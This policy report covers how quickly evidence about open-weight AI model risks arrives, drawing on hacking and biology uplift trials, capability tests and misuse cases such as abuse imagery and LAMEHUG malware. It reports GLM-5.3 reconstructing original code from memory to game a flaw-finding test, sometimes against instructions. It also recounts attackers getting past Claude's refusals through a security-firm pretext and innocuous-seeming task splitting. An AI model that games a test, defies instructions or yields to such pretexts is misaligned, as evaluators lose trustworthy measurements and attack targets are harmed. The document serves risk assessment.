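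CAISI's tests also concentrate on Chinese models. The US government's AI Action Plan directs the agency to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI's reports include gpt-oss only as a comparison. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the Secretary of Commerce presented them as proof that American AI dominates. British and Japanese results are a useful check on CAISI's measurements, though none of this makes those measurements wrong.

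### Why a reassuring result can expire

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Because published weights don't change, a model that has completed an attack will still be able to do so next year, but one that has failed may later succeed if people give it more training, better tools or more attempts.

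GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, more than doubled the earlier model's scores on tests of exploiting flaws. noze reports that Z.ai built both models on the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later stages of training.

On ExploitBench, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. On a private test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.2's scores were therefore out of date within the summer as a measure of what its base model could do.

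This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The results probably differ because the companies trained their models differently. OpenAI added a small set of hacking puzzles after its model had already had extensive general training, and most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. Z.ai expanded its later training more broadly and says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Worst-case fine-tuning on a dangerous skill may therefore miss gains that come from making a model better at long tasks in general.

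Most criminals could not repeat what Z.ai did, because Z.ai knew how it had trained the base model and had far more expertise and computing power. But another AI company or a well-funded state might be able to, and a less skilled attacker could use the result if one of them published it.

Better tools can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The simple additions that Wallace and colleagues tried helped little, but they note that programs that keep track of a long task and divide it among several copies of a model have improved results in other studies. Such programs might have raised gpt-oss's scores too. Anyone can add them after release and combine them with tools that did not exist when the evaluators ran their tests.

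Cheaper computing gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. Suppose each attempt by a model to break into a program costs $10 and has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with $1,000 can make 100 attempts and has about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the price falls to $1, the same money buys 1,000 attempts and success is almost certain.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a private copy of software, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay undetected on a live network.

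Open-weight models are already cheap to run. For tasks that both models could solve reliably, UK AISI paid $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in November 2026 tests by the company Vals, an attack on a simulated network cost $2 to $3 with an open-weight DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. The DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing and cost $20.40.

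A reassuring result about one model can also stop being true of open-weight models in general. In July, Kimi K3, the best open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested, could not build a complete attack on V8. By about 28 August, 36 days after they published that finding, people could download GLM-5.3, which sometimes could. If Kimi K3 had been as good as GLM-5.3 was in Anthropic's tests, it would have had less than a 1% chance of failing on all 41 flaws, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be chance, although the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways.

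Later tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular inserted flaws into publicly available programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. It sometimes did this after Irregular had forbidden it. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in real software has no version without the flaw to compare it with, so these scores may exaggerate the danger.

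The memory problem does not explain all of GLM-5.3's results. In a separate set of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

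Officials who receive a reassuring test result should ask what tools the evaluators used, how many attempts they made and whether they retrained the model. If attackers could do much more in any of these respects, the test needs to be repeated.

### What a late test is still worth

GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so CAISI's assessment could only help defenders prepare for that model. It also gave officials a comparison for models whose weights were still private. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench is hard to interpret alone, but because evaluators had also tested GLM-5.2, officials could see that releasing Kimi K3 would raise the best score among open-weight models by 8 points. Once Moonshot published the weights, 32% became the baseline for the next release.

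The assessment also came before GLM-5.3's weights, by 42 days if CAISI published it on 17 July, the earliest possible date. However, it measured only what GLM-5.2 could already do and gave no sign that Z.ai could more than double some of its scores within weeks. A worst-case study might have given some warning. Evaluators could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June, 73 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and try to improve it themselves. They would probably not have matched Z.ai's training, but even a partial improvement would have shown that the base model could be made more capable.

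Test results from one model predict the next model's capabilities best when the two share a base, and less well when the developer changes the training. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi K3's results may not hold for it. Evaluators would have to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro itself to find out how much of the missing skill an attacker could restore.

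## Studies of how much models help people cause harm

A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether it could help a beginner do the work. Uplift studies test people and models together to find out. They give better evidence about risk than a model's score, but take much longer.

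### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and give them a harmless task that needs the same skills as a harmful one. They randomly assign each participant to a control group, which can use the internet but no AI, or a group that can use both. The uplift is the increase in the share of people who succeed when they have AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. If participants chose their own group, the most skilled might all choose the one with AI, and researchers would wrongly attribute their success to the models.

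Studies can report uplift as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. A rise from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000 is also a ratio of 2, so readers need to know the starting rate to interpret a ratio.

A test score doesn't measure whether users can ask a model useful questions, notice when its answers are wrong and carry out its advice. It also doesn't show whether a search engine would have been enough. An uplift study measures part of the marginal risk directly by comparing people who use the model with a control group who can use only a search engine. For a decision about a new open-weight model, the control group would ideally use the best open-weight model that people can already download. The main trials so far gave their control groups no AI, so they cannot show what one more model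 adds to those already public.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers let 77 participants use large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and limited the other 76 to the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using models. The models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which makes the result more relevant to open-weight models.

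Participants worked alone on five tasks during 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

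The researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance: completing all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research non-profit behind the trial, also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
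| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The first core task came closest to significance. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21. But the steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

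Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to detect a modest effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done biological laboratory work, and Anthropic ran a trial with eight people.

### What so few completions can exclude

The difference between four completions in the model group and five in the internet group is too small to show that models are useless to novices, because one or two lucky people could have reversed the order. The success rates for individual tasks in the table favor the model group. If success at each task were independent, they would imply that about 2.0% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group finish all three core tasks. The real rates were higher in both groups because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others.

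The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Given five completions in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be significant under the trial's statistical test.

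A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Far fewer did, so the power was much lower. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

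The trial did show that success rates were lower than people had expected. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The model group had 77 people, so 27% would have been about 21, but only four finished. However, the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates includes the predicted ratio of 2.25. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result. The trial supports those lower estimates with stronger evidence that the work is hard for any novice than that models help little.

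The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is above 1 is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, well below the nearly threefold effect that cubing 1.42 would suggest. The researchers designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Its estimates still fit the many small advantages of the group with AI access better than an effect of zero would. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices modestly, and a fivefold effect is very unlikely.

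Participants had it easier than an attacker in that they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but a real attacker could take more than the trial's eight weeks and get more practice with the models. The trial also doesn't show how much models would help trained scientists. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

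### Larger effects on written and computer tasks

Models help novices far more when the task is to produce an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of accuracies, about 3.4, is the figure comparable to the laboratory trial's 1.42. On one virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts with only the internet scored 22.2%, and novices without models scored 5.1%.

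Most other biology trials also asked for written answers or plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The table puts them beside later results:

| Trial | Participants | Effect of access to models |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Not significant |
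| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Small group | 1.70 times the control group's score |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Small group | 2.53 times the control group's score |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% |
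| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 are out of date because they tested models much weaker than today's. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards, even though trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. The Mythos trial was larger and found a statistically significant effect, but none of the plans produced in it was fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own models in these trials, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

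### Why the laboratory gains were smaller

Participants in a written test can submit a model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to do the work by hand. The best models working alone beat the novices they were assisting on most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, so a participant could often do well by copying. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching demonstrations taught them things that text did not. Some people also used the models poorly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used the models more did no better on the first core task, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

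The result also depends on what the control group has to work with. On one long design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper, and novices with models lost their advantage, scoring 53% compared with 58% for those without. The researchers suspect that models had mainly been helping people find the right source. Participants also received incomplete instructions for this problem, so its result is less reliable than the others.

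Lack of practical skill explains only part of the failure in the laboratory. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a planning decision that participants had to make on a computer before the hands-on part of one core task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having made this decision correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the obstacle.

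But many of the 56 had requested several options, only one of which was correct, and then used the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who worked from a plan that could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

This makes the trial a poor guide to later models, because a better model can correct bad advice even if it can't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, against 18% in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who found a good plan despite bad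 advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

### Uplift in hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for UK AISI, which found little evidence that AI greatly helps people attack computer networks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of whom had help from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, so the trial may understate how much an open-weight model with its refusals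 removed would help.

RAND published this result on 28 May 2026, and it was out of date within a month. On 25 June, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using models available in April, it solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no real hacking advice and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants, who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, had failed at the harder challenges.

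The retest had no participants or control group because it didn't need them. Uplift trials are useful while the person still does much of the work. Once an AI agent can do a task alone, testing the agent directly is faster and more informative. Agents have largely reached that point in hacking simple targets that have no defenders. Laboratory biology still requires a person to do the physical work, so uplift trials remain important there.

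It is unclear whether AI helps skilled or novice hackers more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and the elite ones up to 4.1 times as many, but less skilled teams did worse with AI. RAND tentatively found the opposite, that novices gain more. Teams in the competition chose whether to use AI, so skill may explain part of the AI teams' advantage. The organiser, Hack The Box, also sells cybersecurity training. RAND's trial has the better design, but its comparison of novices and technical people is too uncertain to settle the question.

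### How late the laboratory result was

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results were published 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. For a government, the delay began earlier, when the models became available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the most capable models in the trial, on 22 May 2025, 272 days (about nine months) before the results were published. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 8 months, an open-weight model would have matched Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026, before the results were public.

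Nobody appears to have measured when open-weight models became as helpful in a laboratory as the models in the trial, but other tests allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, roughly matched o3, one of the trial's models, on written biology tests after OpenAI retrained it. The newest major model in the trial was GPT-5, which participants could use from 7 August. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 on CAISI's tests of general ability. Open-weight models therefore caught up between six months before the trial's results appeared and two months after, depending on the model and the measure.

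The retest of RAND's hacking challenges was also late. It covered two models, including Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights nine days before the retest appeared. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with the best closed models of February 2026.

Developers' written trials arrive much sooner. Anthropic published its Opus 4 result on the day it launched the model. With a capability gap of 4 to 8 months and a response time of 3 months, that result left a usable lead of 1 to 5 months. The laboratory trial's usable lead was between minus 8 and minus 4 months, so the only uplift evidence that came in time in 2025 was from a handful of people writing plans.

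### Ways to get results sooner

Preparation takes up much of a trial's time. METR says the laboratory trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four frontier models while it was running. It proposes a new trial every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as models come out. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model to an existing trial is cheap.

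A permanent laboratory with staff and ethical approval could start a study on the day a model is launched. Eight weeks of work and a month of analysis would give a result in about three months, instead of nine. With the same gap and response time, the usable lead would be between minus 2 and plus 2 months. A standing panel of volunteers would save recruitment time, but it would have to be large because each person can take part as a novice only once.

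Faster trials would still need more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial needs roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as in 2025. The alternative is to measure something that more people achieve. Active Site points out that differences are easier to detect when about half of the participants succeed. However, such a measure is less direct, because a person who gets halfway has not made anything.

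Researchers could also share results privately before publishing them. If Active Site had told governments the outcome when the trial ended, governments would have had it up to 180 days earlier. Interim results would come sooner still, but checking the data five times instead of once more than doubles the risk of a false alarm, unless the researchers set a stricter standard for each check. Interim data on the core tasks would also have been sparse, since only nine people completed them in the entire trial. Progress through the smaller steps would have been a more useful early signal. Officials who act on private results lack the outside criticism that publication brings, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how much such criticism can change the interpretation.

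The quickest option is a proxy test, which evaluators can run on a model in days to predict the result of a trial. To calibrate the test, they would give it to the models from several past trials and compare each model's score with the uplift it produced. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its score alone. One large laboratory trial provides only one data point, which is not enough to show how uplift rises with the score.

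A promising proxy would be the questions that novices typed during the trial, which evaluators could put to each new model to check its advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, a weakness that tests written by experts would miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces another candidate, a set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, but the models do them alone, so evaluators would have to compare the scores with results from a human trial before using them to predict uplift.

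METR plans to rely on such tests between trials and correct them when the next trial's results come in. It warns that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, so it doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back. For open weights, evaluators would have to do the trials first, on closed models, and then run the calibrated test on each open-weight model before its developer publishes it.

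That calibration would need newer data. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Until results from such a trial are available, governments should treat the estimate of 1.4 as describing mid-2025 models and assume that current models help novices more.

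## Misuse incidents and other evidence from released models

Misuse incidents are evidence about real attackers, who choose their own models and targets, whereas uplift trials use volunteers and harmless tasks. But a government learns of an incident only if someone notices the misuse, works out which model the attacker used and reports it. All of this is harder when the weights run on the attacker's own machine, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how much misuse occurs.

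### How misuse becomes evidence

Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to write emails that appear to come from a bank. If the model is closed, its provider has a record of the requests and the account that sent them, so it can spot the fraud before any victim complains and knows which model wrote the emails. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else has such a record. The first evidence is an email in a victim's inbox, and investigators usually can't tell from the text which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

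*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains why misuse of these models is often hard to trace. People who have the weights can turn off watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output) and use the model without anyone else recording their activity. Investigators then depend on what the attacker leaves behind, such as a model's name in the code of a malicious program, a file on a seized computer or a remark in a forum.

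Even investigators who identify the model may not publish its name. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* omits the name of the image model that offenders preferred, because the foundation did not want to publish anything resembling a guide.

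Public reports may capture only a small fraction of a released model's misuse. Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders notice 10% of misuses, identify the model in 5% of those, and publish half of the cases where they identify it. Each misuse then has a 0.25% chance of leading to a public report that names the model, so 1,000 misuses would produce two or three reports on average. After 400 misuses, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports. A government that saw no reports could be 95% confident only that there had been fewer than about 1,200 misuses. If half of all misuses led to such a report, it could be equally confident that there had been fewer than five.

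The calculation assumes that every misuse is equally visible, but the largest harms are easier to see. People would notice a long power cut or an outbreak of an engineered disease, even if they never learned which model had helped cause it. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against a catastrophe than against the use of open-weight models for fraud or spying.

### Abuse imagery from small image models

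The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is the production of child sexual abuse imagery. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection non-profit Thorn, identifies Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, as the model most popular with offenders. Runway ML released its weights in October 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts first saw AI-generated abuse imagery in spring 2023, although the foundation did not say which model had produced it. Public evidence came about eight months after the release, on 24 June 2023, when *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) reported that offenders were using open image models to produce such imagery. Thorn says that this research found misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in particular.

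The foundation's early figures show that little of this misuse reached it through ordinary reports. By October 2023, it had confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery in only 15 reports. Its analysts then examined a single forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in September alone. They spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal. One report can cover many images, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but an official who looked only at the reports would have badly underestimated the problem.

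The forum figures also don't indicate the number of offenders, because the foundation chose one forum and a few members had made large batches of the images. The foundation cannot search private file-sharing networks or encrypted chats. It acknowledged that analysts may have mistaken some realistic AI images for photographs. That mistake becomes more likely as models improve, so the count can fall behind as the problem grows.

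Later figures rose at very different rates:

| What the foundation counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI abuse imagery | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| AI-generated abuse videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| AI-generated abuse images | Over 4,500 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |

The first row comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the second from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), and the third from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports multiplied by about 2.5 and the number of videos by about 265.

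On its web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the foundation says that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The rise from 13 to 3,443 videos is too large to dismiss as a change in search habits, but nobody can say how much of it comes from more offending, bigger batches or better searching.

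A share is easier to interpret than a count, as long as researchers sample the same way each time. Thorn examined a set of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that, in June 2023, realistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared there. When Thorn repeated the analysis for its 2024 case study, the share was still about 1%, but the proportion of AI-generated images that looked like photographs had risen from 66% to 82.8%. Thorn's figures predate the spread of video models, so they do not contradict the foundation's later figures.

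### What the imagery case shows about marginal risk

Offenders' own choices are good evidence that open weights added to this harm. The foundation found in 2026 that open-source models remained their "tool of choice". Members of some forums advised against using cloud services to make abuse imagery because the companies running them might keep records and trace the user. Some forums banned people who used cloud services this way. Users in 2023 had also complained that the filters on hosted services blocked their requests. The controls on closed models deterred these people, and published weights gave them a way around those controls. A capability test cannot show this because it does not measure which models criminals are willing to use.

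The evidence came too late to affect the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model disappeared from Hugging Face in September 2024, 23 months after its release. Thorn thinks Runway probably removed it, but nobody has confirmed this. Copies remained available elsewhere.

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that the model's training data included images of real abuse. Checking the data before training could have given the model's builders a useful warning before release. Thorn considers such checks essential but doubts that they would have been enough in this case, because most offenders use versions that hobbyists have trained further on sexual material.

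The evidence from image models was a leading indicator for video models. The foundation warned in October 2023 about where the technology was heading, more than a year before open-source video models spread in 2025. In February 2025, the British government said it would criminalise creating or supplying models adapted to produce abuse imagery. Parliament was still considering the bill in March 2026, about three years after analysts first saw such imagery. The Free Press Journal later reported that the offence had become law, with sentences of up to five years. Police can use the law to pursue people who adapt models, but it was passed after both the image and video models were public.

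Governments should be careful about applying this experience to other risks. Image models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and an offender needs only the picture to cause harm. A biological attack also takes materials and laboratory work. The abuse case shows that a motivated group will find and adapt open weights within months, but not how soon someone could turn a language model's advice into a weapon.

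### Malware that consulted an open-weight model

Cases that tie an open-weight model to a cyberattack are rarer. The clearest is LAMEHUG, a malicious program that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyberattack response team, discovered in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agency received reports on 10 July about emails to government officials that appeared to come from a ministry and contained the program in an attachment.

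LAMEHUG contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model whose weights Alibaba had published in November 2024, and received Windows commands in return. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, the program then ran the commands and sent documents and system information to servers the attackers controlled.

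Investigators could identify the model because LAMEHUG reached it through Hugging Face's online service, so the model's name was in the program. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that CERT-UA published its findings on 17 July and linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

The attackers used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so they gave up much of the privacy that open weights offer. Hugging Face could have had records of their requests and could have cut off their access. If they had run Qwen on their own server, investigators might have found only an unfamiliar network address. Known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers and those who were only experimenting.

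LAMEHUG was a real attack, with emails sent to real officials, but it is weak evidence that the model made the attack more harmful. A programmer could have hard-coded simple commands for gathering documents. Having a model write them may help the program avoid security software that looks for fixed commands, and Splunk, a security company, considers this kind of adaptation a new step in malware. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes the attack as an apparent proof of concept. Either way, the attackers were learning to build a model into their tools, and a better model could later do more of the work.

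In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a program that used gpt-oss-20b to write the code for a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The model was the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It showed that such an attack was technically possible, but no criminal had used it.

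| Case | Weights public | First known misuse | Public report | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | By June 2023 | 24 June 2023 | Real misuse |
| LAMEHUG, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | November 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Real attack |
| PromptLock, gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | None | August 2025 | Demonstration |

In both real cases, the public report came about eight months after the weights were released. CERT-UA took only a week to publish, so faster reporting would have saved almost no time. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the misuse, partly because attackers took time to start.

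Public incident registers help people find such cases, but their totals are easy to misread because a single entry can represent one email or thousands. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists LAMEHUG as one incident and names both the model and the company that hosted it. Fraud is likely to be missing from such registers altogether, because a fraudulent message normally contains no code that names a model.

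### Misuse of closed models as an early signal

The provider of a closed model can see from its records which tasks attackers want help with and where the model fails to help, often before an open-weight model can do the same tasks.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and divided the operation into steps that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each campaign. It added that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

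Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces, such as network addresses, that others could use to check its account. Some doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that such claims were meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence. China denied involvement.

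Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the work needs independent confirmation, because only Anthropic has the full records and it had a commercial interest in the story. Critics mostly disputed this estimate. Even if people did far more of the work, a capable group still tried to hand over long sequences of hacking tasks to an AI agent. That makes tests such as UK AISI's simulated network attack more relevant, because they measure the ability these attackers wanted.

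The report also left some time to act. If the attackers used Claude Opus 4.1, the newest Claude model when Anthropic detected them in mid-September, the capability had been available since 5 August 2025. In UK AISI's tests from that period, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity, so an open-weight model would have matched Opus 4.1 between February and June 2026. A government that started work when Anthropic published its report on 13 November, and needed three months, would have had a measure in force by 13 February. Its usable lead would have been between minus one week, meaning the measure came a week too late, and almost four months. A confidential warning in mid-September would have added two months.

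Providers' reports cover only people willing to use a service that could monitor them, so they are not evidence that attackers prefer closed models. The spies who used Claude Code may have accepted the risk of being monitored because no open-weight model was good enough, or because Claude Code was convenient. If quality was the reason, similar groups will move to open-weight models as these improve. Providers would then report fewer attacks even if the total was rising, and a government that relied on their reports would become less cautious while the threat grew.

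### Downloads, altered copies, costs and forum talk

Some other signals appear within days of a release and are easier to collect than incidents. Most of them measure exposure, meaning how many people could misuse a model and how easily. A simple formula separates exposure from harm:

**expected harm = people with access × share who attempt misuse × share who succeed × harm per success**

Download counts are a rough guide to the first term only. If one in 10,000 of GLM-5.3's 94,403 early downloads went to someone who planned an attack, there would be about nine such people, and if one in a million did, there would probably be none. The count is also unreliable, because one company may download the same file many times and the total leaves out copies shared privately. Download counts are most useful for judging whether it is still worth asking hosting sites to remove a model.

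Copies advertised as having their safeguards removed are more useful evidence for a government, because they show that attackers no longer need the skill to remove safeguards themselves. The time between a model's release and the first working copy measures how long its refusals lasted in practice. But an advertisement does not prove that the copy works. The changes may have failed or damaged the model's abilities, and many people want such copies for fiction or security research. Some offers are disguised malware. The Hacker News reports that one version of LAMEHUG had a file name that presented it as an "uncensored" AI image generator. Evaluators therefore need to test an altered copy before they count it as evidence.

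A copy of a model can be much stronger evidence because of its purpose. In December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that offenders had trained to imitate identified victims. Training a model on images of abuse harms the children in them again, so these models are evidence of harm as well as exposure.

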